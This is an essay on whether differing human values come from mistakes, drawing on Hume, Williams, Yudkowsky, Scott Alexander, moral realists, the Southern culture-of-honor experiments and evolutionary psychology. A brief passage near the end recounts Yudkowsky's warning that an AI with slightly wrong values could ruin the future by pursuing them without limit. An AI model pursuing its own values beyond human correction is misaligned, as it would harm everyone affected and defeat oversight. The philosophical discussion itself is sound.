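# Are differing human values the result of error, and by what standard could a desire be mistaken?

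## What does it mean to call a desire mistaken?

A desire is the state of mind of wanting something, such as a cup of tea, a child or the end of an injustice. Philosophers dispute what that state consists in but largely agree on its usual signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself some, enjoy the thought of it, find her mind returning to it, and judge that tea seems a good idea.

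People want very different things, even when their bodies, brains and upbringings are much alike. One possible explanation is that some of them are mistaken. Error often explains differences in belief. If two people add up the same bill and get different totals, at least one of them has made a mistake. Whether error can also explain differences in desire is a question in ethics and the philosophy of mind, and the answer depends on what, if anything, a desire can get right.

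### Basic and derived desires

People want some things for their own sake and others for what they expect to get from them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume illustrated the difference in *An enquiry concerning the principles of morals* (1751). A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason, because he does not avoid it to get anything else. He might instead say that he wants health so that he can work, work so that he can earn money, and money because it buys pleasure, but he could give no further reason for wanting pleasure. Hume concluded that the chain of reasons cannot go on for ever, so there must be something that people find desirable "on its own Account".

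The desire at the end of such a chain is a basic desire, a desire for something for its own sake. The desires that lead up to it are derived desires, which a person has because he believes their objects lead to something else he wants. (Philosophers more often say "intrinsic" and "instrumental".) A desire can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep if things went badly. A desire is probably at least partly basic if some of it would remain without the further benefit. A person's values are their stable basic desires and the priorities among them, so they include a lifelong love of music but not a sudden craving for a mango.

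When someone wants one thing and comes to think that a second thing would make it more likely, they normally start to want the second thing too, and the more useful it seems, the more they want it. This derived desire depends partly on a belief, and the belief may be false.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave what has become the standard example of a desire based on a false belief in *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic. He believes the bottle in front of him holds gin, but it holds petrol, so he wants to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. He has two desires, one for gin and one for what is in the bottle, and the second exists only because of his false belief. If he learns that the bottle holds petrol, he will no longer want what is in it, but he will still want gin and will look for another bottle. Williams concluded that the man has no reason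 to drink the petrol, although he thinks he has one, and that if he does drink it, he acts rationally relative to what he believes.

So a derived desire can be mistaken in at least one clear sense, because it can depend on a false belief. If the man wants gin only to relax, his desire for gin is also derived, and we can check whether gin does relax him. But this check works only on desires that depend on a belief, and at some point it reaches something he wants for its own sake.

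### Hume's claim that passions represent nothing

Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, from his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, that desires cannot go wrong in any other way. His word is "passion", which covers emotions as well as desires. He held that something can be contrary to truth or reason only if it is a kind of copy that fails to agree with what it represents. The belief that it is raining is a copy in this sense, and a dry street shows it to be false. On his view, a passion is "an original existence" with no "representative quality". Being angry is a condition, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, and it copies nothing that it could fail to agree with.

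Hume allowed that people may call a passion unreasonable in two cases. The first is when it rests on a belief that something exists when it does not, as when someone lies awake fearing a burglar but the noise came from the cat. The second is when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. He also described longing for a piece of fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and no longer wanting it once he is convinced that it is not. In all such cases, he added, the fault properly lies in the judgement, not the passion. He held that without a false judgement, no preference is contrary to reason, however strange. His best-known example is a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger.

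Hume thought that a desire could deserve condemnation without being mistaken, and his later *Enquiry* illustrates this by comparing two killers. Oedipus made a mistake of fact, because he killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father. Nero knew everything relevant when he had his mother Agrippina killed. Hume traced the horror that people feel at Nero to sentiments that they have and he had lost. On this account, we can say a great deal against Nero's desires, but doing so condemns him rather than corrects him. Anyone who claims that differing values come from error must therefore show that the desires are mistaken, not just that they are ugly or dangerous.

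The *Treatise* argument is weakest where it compares passions to thirst and height, because a desire for tea is about tea, while being more than five feet tall is not about anything. *The Myth of Original Existence* notes that Hume does not say passions contain no ideas that could give them an object, although some readers interpret him that way. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, he says that the object of pride is the self. His argument needs only the narrower claim that a desire can be about tea without describing tea.

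### Direction of fit

Twentieth-century philosophers developed something like that narrower claim under the name "direction of fit". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) summarizes the example behind it, from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and lists what he buys. The two lists might match word for word, but they serve different purposes, so a mismatch with the basket calls for different corrections. If both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should put the margarine back.

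A belief is like a detective's list of what a shopper buys, which is supposed to match the world. A desire is like the shopper's own list, because when it and the world do not match, the world has to change. Lauria (2017), in *The "Guise of the Ought-to-Be"*, gives the example of Sam, who should give up his belief that it is sunny in London if it is raining. If he wants it to be sunny, the rain frustrates his desire but is not by itself a good reason to stop wanting sunshine. The fox who decides that he never wanted the grapes, having found that he cannot reach them, has gone wrong. A belief also resembles a statement, while a desire resembles a command, and "Shut the door" is not false when the door is open.

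Philosophers disagree about what the metaphor of direction of fit means. Some take it to describe how beliefs and desires behave, since beliefs tend to give way to contrary evidence while desires tend to persist and produce action. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues instead that it is normative, a claim about what ought to match what. A crude version of that reading faces an obvious objection, because the world surely ought not to fit a sadist's desires. Other critics would drop the metaphor altogether. It is harder to reject the contrast that prompted it, which is that failing to match the facts is a fault in a belief but not, by itself, in a desire.

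Lauria distinguishes the satisfaction of a desire from its correctness. A mental state's correctness condition is whatever must hold for the state to be accurate. For a belief, that condition is truth. For a desire, getting what one wants is different from wanting the right thing. In his example, a virtuous Juliet may want the right thing and not get it, while a vicious Romeo wants the wrong thing and gets it. So if desires have a correctness condition, nobody can find it by checking which desires are satisfied.

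It is hard to see how a basic desire could be mistaken. Unlike the desire in the petrol case, it does not depend on a belief about means, and a mismatch with the facts does not count against it. But a basic desire might be mistaken when someone wants a thing for its own sake with a poor idea of what it is like. Williams allowed that someone who imagines an outcome more concretely may lose the desire for it. A defender of Hume can reply that this person wanted the thing as they pictured it, and that the mistake was in the picture. It is not obvious which description is better, and neither identifies an error when two people see the same thing clearly and still want different things.

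### Standards of error

Calling something mistaken means comparing it with a standard. A kitchen clock that is ten minutes fast is wrong by the official time. But if its owner set it ahead so that she would stop missing her train, it is working as she intended. These two judgments do not contradict each other because they are based on different standards.

A standard of error for desires is whatever a desire must fail to match to count as mistaken. People seldom name the standard for beliefs because nearly everyone takes it to be truth, but basic desires have no such default. Someone who calls a basic desire mistaken without naming a standard has therefore made an incomplete claim. The claim is also awkward to argue with, because the person making it can always switch to another standard when the first doesn't give the result they want.

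A desire could be called mistaken by five main standards. The first is reward, the signal in the brain, or in a learning program, that strengthens whatever led to it. A desire is mistaken by this standard if accurate learning from reward would not have taught the person to have it. The second is fitness, by which a desire is mistaken if it makes the person less successful at passing on their genes, through their own offspring or those of their relatives. The third is the maker's intention, by which a desire is mistaken if it differs from what a parent, designer or creator meant the person to want. The fourth is the idealised self, by which a desire is mistaken if the person would not have it if they were fully informed, reasoned soundly and reflected carefully. The fifth is the good, by which a desire is mistaken if the thing desired is not in fact good.

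Some of these come from theories of what desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with mechanisms of reward-based learning. In the usual neuroscientific picture, as Lauria and Deonna (2017) describe it in their *Introduction* to *The Nature of Desire*, a creature that wants a banana anticipates a reward and then compares what it expected with what it got. The difference is a prediction error. That is an error in a forecast, and it takes a further argument to show that wanting the banana was an error too. Other philosophers hold that to desire something is for it to appear good. If they are right, then contrary to Hume, a desire represents something and could represent it wrongly.

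### The case of Ana and Bea

An invented example helps distinguish the standards. Ana and Bea are identical twins who grew up together. Ana wants children above all, while Bea wants to climb mountains and have no children. Their parents wanted them both to be doctors.

Some versions of the story would be easy to judge. If Ana wanted children only so that someone would look after her in old age, and her children were going to emigrate, her desire would be mistaken in the same way as the desire to drink the petrol. So would Bea's desire not to have children, if she had it only because she wrongly believed that mothers cannot climb. The harder case is one in which both desires are basic. Each twin wants what she wants for its own sake and has a fair idea of what it involves.

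The twins might still share a deeper desire, such as a desire for a full life, and differ only over what a full life contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a desire for one particular way of fulfilling a basic desire a "realizer" desire, as when someone wants to be civil and therefore wants not to yell at a drunk under the window. If the twins' conflicting desires are realizer desires, one of them could simply be wrong about what would give her a full life. But "a full life" may just be a label for whatever each twin wants most, in which case they share little more than the phrase.

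The difference between Ana's and Bea's desires does not alone show that either is mistaken. Ana wants to have children and Bea wants to have none, and both can get what they want. If they instead disagreed about whether a certain mountain was over 8,000 metres high, one of them would have to be wrong. The parents' wish for Bea may well compete with her own, but two people can also compete for the last seat on a bus without either being in error. Inferring error from difference requires a further premise, for instance that two people so alike would want the same things unless something had gone wrong in one of them.

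The parents might say that their daughters have a reason to study medicine whatever the daughters want. Williams discussed a family who think this way, from Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave. All of Owen's male ancestors were soldiers, and his family insist that he must join the army, though he hates everything about military life. They would not withdraw this claim even if they learned that none of Owen's own motives would lead him to join, and Williams asked what they could then mean by it. The same question applies to anyone who thinks that Ana ought to want mountains, or that Bea ought to want children. Either twin could be mistaken, or both, or neither. The parents could be mistaken too, since their wish for two doctors is itself a desire.

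## Why think that differing values come from mistakes?

Inferring error from the difference between Ana and Bea takes a further premise, and calculators suggest what it could be. When two calculators of the same make show different answers to the same sum, nobody concludes that calculators just have different outlooks. One of them has a fault, or someone pressed a wrong key. The argument that differing values come from error treats people in the same way:

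1. Organisms with similar bodies, brains and upbringings share the machinery that produces values.
2. The same machinery, working properly on the same information, gives the same output.
3. Some of these organisms have different basic desires, although no difference in their needs or circumstances explains why. (Differences of this kind are free variation.)
4. Therefore something went wrong in at least one of them. Either the machinery failed, or it had false or missing information.

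The argument depends mostly on the claim that the same machinery gives the same output, and how plausible that is depends on what counts as information. If information means everything that has ever reached the twins' brains, the claim is believable, but Ana and Bea have not had the same information. Perhaps Ana spent a summer looking after a baby cousin while Bea was at a climbing camp. Their values would then differ because their experiences did, and having different experiences is not a mistake. If information means only facts about the world, such as what raising a child is like, the twins could in principle share all of it. But the claim is then a bold one, because it implies that the facts alone settle what a healthy brain will want, whatever order it learns them in and whatever it became attached to first.

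The phrase "working properly" is also hard to apply to brains. A calculator works properly when it gets the arithmetic right, and we can check the arithmetic without using the calculator. Biologists can measure how similar two brains are, but even if the brains were identical, we couldn't infer from that what either was supposed to want.

### Yudkowsky's account of moral error

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, developed a version of this argument in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), a reply to the philosopher Richard Chappell. Yudkowsky had proposed that when Bob calls something wrong, he means roughly that it is wrong by Bob's own morality. Chappell asked what happens when Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob's norms prohibit abortion, then on Yudkowsky's account Bob's statement is true and Sally has nothing to deny.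 But she is obviously disagreeing with him, so Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky's theory was not a theory of morality.

Yudkowsky replied that Bob may be wrong about what his own norms prohibit. He thinks of a person's morality as a computation, and people can have a computation's complete instructions without knowing what it will produce. His example is a Turing machine, a very simple abstract computer, with only six states and two symbols. It writes more than 10<sup>1439</sup> ones before it stops, which nobody could tell just by reading its short list of rules. On this view, Bob could likewise have a morality without knowing all of its verdicts.

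Bob can therefore go wrong in several ways. He may have his facts wrong, for instance by believing that fetuses are aware of the outside world. Correcting this would change only his derived desires, as with the man who wanted to drink petrol. He may have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness, so that learning more would change his general rules for which beings matter in themselves. There may be a sound moral argument he has never come across. Yudkowsky also imagines that Bob grew up as a Christian and now rejects that influence, but does not notice that it still affects how he weighs the considerations about abortion. Or Bob may think that the word of God settles what is right, and so adopt rules that Yudkowsky thinks he would drop if he understood the universe correctly.

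Hume could accept nearly all of this, because in most of these cases Bob has a false belief about what his values imply, and the values themselves are not mistaken. But Yudkowsky leaves far more room for error than Hume did. He allows that someone who is sincere and well informed about the case at hand can still misreport what he values for its own sake. The account fits verdicts like Bob's better than it fits simple desires like Ana's desire for children, which she did not reach through a long calculation that could have gone wrong.

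Yudkowsky says that Bob's mistake amounts to a disagreement with Sally only if they are both talking about the same thing and can be wrong about it. He illustrates this with a conversation between an unrealistically sophisticated Bob and Sally. Bob thinks that most humans ought to be persuadable that abortion is wrong. Sally thinks that most would instead agree with her if they knew the facts she knows and had heard the same arguments. They believe that they disagree because each assumes that they share a moral frame of reference. Sally points out that this assumption could be wrong, since neither can directly inspect their own frame. Bob replies that their frames only need to be similar enough to give the same answer on this question. Sally agrees to assume so until someone proves otherwise, and concludes that "at least one of us must be mistaken". Bob adds that the exception would be if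 their frames differed in a way that no argument could resolve, as if one of them were a paperclip maximiser. In that case, their mistake would be to think that they meant the same thing by "right".

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky compares it with a machine that wants the same for pencils. The two act differently but do not disagree, because there is no question to which they give different answers. He thinks it would be extreme to say that another human being differs from us in this way. In his view, even a psychopath shares a frame with the rest of us if he would, once fully informed, choose to take a pill that cured him. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if he learned that neurological damage had weakened his ability to care about others.

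So his inference from differing values to error also requires that the two people share a frame. The evidence that they do is mostly that they are both human.

### Do humans share enough?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Chappell objected that Bob and Sally could disagree even if no argument could move one of them. He thought that morality by its nature involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents, and that some people cannot be persuaded. Bob might keep his view against every argument, contradict himself elsewhere, and change only if he had brain surgery. Chappell would still call him mistaken, and he doubted that Yudkowsky could, if Bob's morality is whatever Bob would accept after hearing the facts and arguments. Another commenter suspected that Chappell's position depended on the phrase "fully reasonable", since a brilliant pencil maximiser would presumably not qualify.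 Chappell accepted that he had no further analysis to offer. He said that there are basic facts about what is reasonable, and that explanation has to stop somewhere.

Other commenters doubted that humans are as similar as Yudkowsky's argument requires. Virge asked whether he would tell a gay man that, if fully informed, he would take a pill to become straight. Sexual preference varies among people who are neither ill nor uninformed, so other preferences might as well. Roko thought that evolution had given humans a common set of disgusts and attractions, but only for situations that their ancestors often met. A new question can resemble two old ones. People with the same instincts can therefore disagree about abortion, because those who think of it as helping a member of the tribe will tend to accept it, while those who think of it as infanticide will not. Zubon asked whether people who learned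 that they care about others too much, compared with other people, would take a pill to care less. Few would, which suggests that those who would take a pill to care more already value caring and are not simply correcting a departure from the human norm.

The strongest counterexample to the argument from similarity is a machine that one commenter called a "something maximizer", which makes as many copies as it can of whatever object it is given. If one such machine is given a paperclip and another a pencil, their goals will always differ, even though their hardware is identical and neither has malfunctioned. If human brains form some of their basic desires this way, by fixing on something encountered early and keeping it, two people could differ as the machines do. Ana's summer with the baby would then have set one of her basic desires, as the paperclip set the first machine's goal.

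Yudkowsky replied that readers had misread him. He claimed only that people usually underestimate how much they share, not that all humans end up in the same moral frame. He also limited his claim to values that a person would enforce on others, which he did not expect to include a taste for pepperoni pizza or a sexual orientation. Ana's desire for children and Bea's desire for mountains look much more like a sexual orientation than like a view about abortion, because neither twin thinks that everyone should live as she does. So even if Yudkowsky is right about Bob and Sally, that doesn't show that either twin has made a mistake.

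### Alexander on value differences

If mistakes produce many apparent differences in values, those differences should often turn out, on a closer look, not to be clashes of basic desires. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, argued in *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (2018) that they do. He was replying to people who thought liberals and conservatives want incompatible things and can at best agree not to fight.

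Some of Alexander's examples are differences of belief. Two people may both want poor countries to do well, but one favours foreign aid because she thinks it helps them, while the other opposes it because he thinks it props up corrupt governments. Alexander even considers the hijackers of 11 September 2001. If he had believed that their form of Islam was literally true, that the West was destroying it, and that a spectacular attack would rouse people everywhere against oppression, he might have wanted what they wanted. He does not claim to know that this was their reasoning, and they may also have thought that American lives were worth nothing. He advises against assuming a strange basic desire when a strange belief would explain the same act.

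Some people say that a country should look after its own citizens first, and others say that foreigners count equally. Alexander observes that almost nobody acts on either principle. Those who say that foreigners count equally do not campaign to move the American healthcare budget for the poor to clinics in Africa, where each dollar would do more. Some who say that their own country comes first wanted the government to help Japan after its tsunami. Alexander imagines two men who want much the same things but declare opposite principles. Both care more about their wives than about strangers, and both give a little to Africa. One treats his devotion to his wife as an exception and declares that all people matter equally. The other treats his donation as the exception and declares that those closest to us matter most.

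This is good evidence that people's stated principles are a poor guide to their basic desires. It is weaker evidence of error. In Alexander's account, American liberals and conservatives had mixed instincts about immigration all along, and their attitudes changed within about ten years because changing became convenient, not because anyone discovered a mistake. He finds differences that he cannot explain away even among people who share his politics. He and a former girlfriend agreed on nearly every political and social question, but she thought it axiomatic that creating extra happy people is good, and he thought it axiomatic that it is not. They debated this about a dozen times and came no closer to agreeing. He also found that he would trade away half of all species for something useful, if they were obscure snails and sponges, while fellow environmentalists who shared his politics were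 horrified.

If error explained most differences in values, we would expect the differences to be smallest between people who are alike, well informed and willing to keep talking. Alexander's best examples of basic differences involve such people. These examples are anecdotes, and a dozen conversations are not ideal reflection, but they still count against the argument from similarity.

A week later, in *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018), Alexander suggested how people with the same needs could end up with different basic desires. Life in groups poses problems that few people can work out explicitly, so evolution and culture supply rules of thumb, or heuristics. A scholar, for example, might calculate how much punishment it takes to deter crime, but most people feel angry when someone wrongs them. Some turn that anger into an idea of justice, a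 balance that the crime has upset. Some come to hold that wrongdoers must suffer whether or not this prevents future crime, and a derived desire has then become a basic one. Alexander thinks something similar happens with healthy food, sexual purity, property and nature, and that people differ mainly in how far this process has gone in them.

If a desire is mistaken whenever it has outlived its original purpose, then wanting punishment for its own sake is a mistake, but so is almost every other basic desire. Alexander tests this standard in a dialogue. Sophisticus tells Simplicio that his desire to see murderers suffer is an obsolete rule of thumb misfiring. Simplicio agrees, but says the same is true of the desire to keep Yellowstone National Park. People enjoy green landscapes because their ancestors found food there, and they no longer need landscapes for that. Sophisticus protests that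 only the first desire aims at suffering. Simplicio replies that both put a leftover preference ahead of people's welfare, since paving the park would create jobs and cheaper housing. Alexander adds that the desire to relieve suffering may itself have begun as a way to gain allies and status. A utilitarian, who thinks that the greatest total welfare is the highest good, would then also be acting on a leftover rule of thumb.

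A reader objected that the account assumes everyone started with the same aims. He asked whether other readers would want to live in a communist's utopia, or a devout Muslim's, if it worked exactly as promised. If they wouldn't, he said, the disagreement is about more than methods.

### The moral realists' explanation

Moral realists hold that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. They have their own reason to blame error, because they need to explain why people disagree about those truths. The disagreements that would trouble them most are those that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls radical, which would remain even if everyone involved were informed, careful and unbiased. Realists reply that few disagreements are radical, or at least that nobody has shown otherwise.

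They offer several explanations for the rest. Some disagreements are only apparent. Two societies may judge polygamy differently because their conditions differ, even though both judgements follow from a deeper principle they share. Richard Boyd thinks most of the others depend on ordinary facts, as when people disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. Michael Smith points to the same sort of distortions that mislead scientists. Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau add self-interest, which makes people resist a moral view that would condemn what they want to do. David Brink blames a lack of systematic reflection. Derek Parfit thought it too early to give up hope of agreement even among philosophers, because people have pursued moral reasoning free from religion for only a short time.

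This is the calculator argument with moral truth in place of arithmetic. It fills one of the gaps because it specifies what question the right answer would answer. But its scope is narrower, because realists are explaining moral beliefs, and a person can have a basic desire without a moral belief about it. For example, Ana and Bea could agree on every moral question and still want different lives.

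### Honour and insult in the American South

Testing any of these explanations would mean removing the mistakes and seeing whether the differences disappeared too. The philosopher Richard Brandt came close to doing this in the 1950s when he studied the Hopi, a Native American people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways he could not trace to different factual beliefs. Michele Moody-Adams later criticised his study, and one of her general objections is that cultures are not the clearly bounded units that such comparisons require.

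The case philosophers have discussed most in recent years comes from psychology. White men in the American South commit more homicides arising from arguments and conflicts than white men in the North, but not more homicides during robberies or burglaries. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attribute this to a "culture of honor", in which a man who lets an insult pass loses standing. Many early settlers of the South came from herding communities on the fringes of Britain. A thief can drive off a whole herd, so where the law was far away, a reputation for retaliating helped a man protect his animals.

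*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) reports three experiments on white male students at the University of Michigan. The paper counts a student as southern if he had lived in the South for at least six years. Each student walked down a narrow hallway, where an accomplice bumped into him with a shoulder and called him an "asshole" unless he was in the control group.

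The first experiment had 83 students. Observers judged that 65 per cent of the northerners were more amused than angry, while 85 per cent of the southerners were at least as angry as amused. The students then completed a story in which a man makes repeated passes at another man's fiancée. In the second experiment, with 173 students, the researchers measured changes in saliva levels of the hormones cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which rises before contests.

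| | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story ended with violence or a threat of it | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Average rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

The third experiment, with 148 students, included a game of "chicken". After the bump, another accomplice, who was 6 feet 3 inches tall and weighed 250 pounds, walked straight at the student down a hallway with room for only one of them. On average, southerners who had not been insulted gave way when he was 108 inches away, while insulted southerners waited until he was 37 inches away. The insult made little difference to northerners. Insulted southerners also thought that a witness to the bump would see them as less manly.

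Cohen and colleagues found no effect on some measures. Insulted southerners were no more likely than others to see anger in photographs of faces, to expect fights in ambiguous situations, or to volunteer for stronger electric shocks. The students were also unusual, in that they came from well-off families and the southerners among them had chosen to study in the North. The study left out Black, Hispanic and Jewish students. The researchers argue that a representative sample would probably have shown a larger gap.

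The difference also appears outside the laboratory, although the evidence is weaker. In *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen describe sending employers letters from a fictitious job applicant who had killed someone in a conflict over honour. Companies in the South and West were more likely than northern ones to reply with understanding. But Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) notes that some of the original differences were not statistically significant. Later researchers have linked honour to outcomes such as suicide and risk-taking, but Lopez (2024) notes in *Beyond the Dichotomy* that they have relied almost entirely on classifying whole states as honour or dignity states, which is a crude measure of any one person's values.

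The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich think this disagreement might well be radical. Northerners and southerners do not seem to differ over any fact that would explain it, and neither side is obviously more biased. Critics, following Brink, answer that reflecting too little is also a shortcoming. Simon Fitzpatrick argues that people absorb the norms of their group without noticing and seldom examine them, so the difference might shrink if they did. Doris and his colleagues admit their claim is tentative.

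The experiments don't show whether the difference in values comes from a mistake. Hormone levels and a refusal to step aside show how a man reacts within minutes of an insult, not what he would endorse when calm. Nor did anyone test whether the difference remained after correcting the students' beliefs or having them reflect. The results do count against the simplest version of the argument from similarity. In the third experiment, northern and southern students were alike in family income, parents' education, test scores and churchgoing, and the accomplice used the same insult on students from both regions. The insulted southerners still reacted differently from the insulted northerners, and the most likely explanation is that they had learned different things growing up. Anyone who calls that difference an error would need to say which group had learned the wrong thing.

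### Smyth's case against factual ignorance

Most realists explain moral disagreement largely by ignorance of ordinary facts. Boyd expects that agreement on the facts would end almost all everyday moral disagreement. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, replies that this explanation nearly always fails for the disagreements that matter most, such as those over slavery or basic equality.

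One of his reasons is that beliefs that seem factual are often moral beliefs. An example is the belief that some group is less than human, which people often treat as a factual mistake that explains past bigotry. In the twelfth century, the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human. He was addressing Jews directly and reproaching them for rejecting Christ, so he can hardly have thought that they lacked human intelligence. He was denying them the moral standing of a human. The only purely factual belief involved was that Jews deny the divinity of Jesus, which is true.

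Smyth's other main reason is that people often reach a verdict first and then look for facts to support it. Someone who wants to exterminate cockroaches may say they spread disease. If he learned that they don't, he would probably still want them gone, because his real motive is disgust. Smyth thinks the death penalty debate is similar. Supporters and opponents argue about whether the penalty deters murder, but he asks readers whether they would switch sides if their opponents turned out to be right about deterrence.

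Smyth draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that gut intuition produces the great majority of moral judgements. If it produces 75 per cent of them, the chance that any two moral beliefs both come from intuition is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent, and the chance that both come mainly from factual beliefs is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because the 75 per cent is an assumption and two people who disagree are not a random pair. Whatever the true share, if factual beliefs did not produce a moral view, correcting them will probably not remove it.

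Smyth has not shown that moral differences involve no error. He allows that gut intuitions might track moral truth, in which case someone with the wrong intuitions would be mistaken. But a defender of the argument from similarity would then have to find the fault in the intuition itself, which is much harder than finding a false belief about cockroaches.

Smyth also turns the realists' other explanations against them. If self-interest and upbringing distort moral beliefs in general, they presumably distort the realist's own. When Fitzpatrick suggests that disagreements might end if people reflected properly, Smyth answers that hardly anyone came to oppose slavery through such reflection. Predicting that everyone would reach the right view if they did reflect doesn't help either. Someone who learns that a red light is shining on an object can't go on trusting that the object is red just because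 it might look red in daylight. Likewise, anyone who explains other people's values by error needs some reason to think that his own values are not also errors.

### Would reflection bring agreement?

The answer then depends on what people would want if their mistakes were gone. Smyth declines to guess, and he thinks the actual variety of human opinion is no evidence either way about what ideal reasoners would conclude. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, calls the idea that most humans would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

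Carlsmith is responding to Yudkowsky's later work, in which Yudkowsky warns that an artificial intelligence with even slightly wrong values could ruin the future if it pursued them without limit. Yudkowsky argues that such a system's beliefs would improve, because false beliefs lead to predictions that turn out wrong and can be corrected, but its values need not, because nothing similarly corrects a basic desire. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument does not apply to humans. People do share bodies, genes, ways of thinking and ways of growing up, but nobody has shown that this is enough to give them the same basic values. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians are alike in all of these respects and often read the same blogs. Yet if they could have exactly what they wanted, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only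 about preventing suffering, would prefer it empty.

Carlsmith also mentions egoists, who can be at odds even if they are perfect copies of each other. If Bob wants pleasure for Bob and Sally wants pleasure for Sally, their minds could run on identical principles and they would still compete for the last piece of cake, without either having made a mistake. Carlsmith still thinks that a great many people would do far better with the future than a paperclip maximiser would, but he objects that Yudkowsky's optimism about humans lacks the evidence it needs.

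William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse go further in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), arguing that convergence is unlikely. They accept that many moral disputes come from disputes about facts, and that people with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them as means while disagreeing about ends. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the United States government pushed it to and its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

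People have so far done very little moral reflection, and on this view that is why their values look similar. Two walkers who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will have put them far apart. In the same way, more reflection could pull people's values apart even if nobody made a mistake.

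Baumann (2021) explains in *In Search of the Trinity* that Parfit thought we cannot rationally keep a view if people as well placed as we are to judge the question disagree with us and we cannot explain why they are more likely to be wrong. Philosophers who had spent their lives on ethics seemed to disagree in this way, so he set out to show that the best versions of three rival traditions recommend the same principles. One tradition judges principles by their results, another by whether everyone could rationally will them, and the third by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. Their defenders, he wrote, "are climbing the same mountain on different sides". Baumann objects that even if the verdicts match, the three theories still differ on why an act is wrong. Parfit himself chose and revised the versions that agree, so their agreement is not evidence that the people who hold these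 theories would agree.

If there are moral truths independent of our attitudes, people who reflect on their values could converge on them, as climbers converge on a summit. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that without such truths, reflection would have no common endpoint. Removing contradictions and factual errors would still leave many questions open, such as which experiences are best and how to trade one good against another. People would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far to depart from them, and different choices could lead to different values.

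If there are such truths, people are more likely to come to agree in their beliefs, but perhaps not in their desires. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner. This person might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection they would see no reason to put their partner's interests ahead of anyone else's, and would spend the money differently. Few people would cancel the present for that reason.

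## Is variation among near-identical organisms just noise?

The argument from similarity starts from the claim that people share the machinery that produces their values, and Yudkowsky also relies on this claim when he infers error from difference. Evolutionary biology supports the claim. It also suggests that people may still differ because random disturbances push each person slightly away from a common design. If such disturbances were the only reason people's values differ, a person with unusual values might resemble the misfiring calculator after all.

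### Why complex adaptations are nearly universal

In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) asked how there can be a single human nature when almost every person has a unique set of genes. Their answer concerns adaptations, which are traits that spread because they helped an organism or its relatives reproduce. A complex adaptation, such as an eye or the womb, has many parts that only work together, and hundreds or thousands of genes may guide its development.

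Sexual reproduction keeps breaking up combinations of genes, because each child gets a random half of each parent's. If a mechanism needed particular versions of 20 genes, and a person had an even chance of having the right version of each, only about one person in a million would have all 20 (0.5<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.000001), and that person's children would almost certainly lack the full set. So the genes can depend on one another only if nearly everyone has all of them. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that complex adaptations must be nearly universal within a species, in the mind as well as the body.

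The sexes are only an apparent counterexample. Women and men have different complex organs, but both carry nearly all the genes for both sets, and a gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between them. Experience can also act as a switch. A female ant becomes a worker or a queen depending on what she eats as a larva, and neither outcome is a malfunction.

Most genetic differences between people are not switches of this kind. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation within a population that comes from genetic differences. Genes give people two legs, but the number of legs has almost no heritability because hardly anyone differs. When a trait strongly affects reproduction, selection tends to spread the best version until everyone has it. Tooby and Cosmides therefore infer that a highly heritable difference is usually not an adaptation.

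Tooby and Cosmides suggest that much of this variation is a by-product of defence against disease. Microbes evolve quickly to exploit the proteins that are common among their hosts, so unusual proteins protect a host. They compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Residents can use all three in the same way, but termites can eat only the wooden one. In the brain, varied proteins have small side effects, as if everyone had begun identical and then received 10,000 microscopic lesions in random places. For example, everyone might have the same mechanism for anger, but some people get angry more easily.

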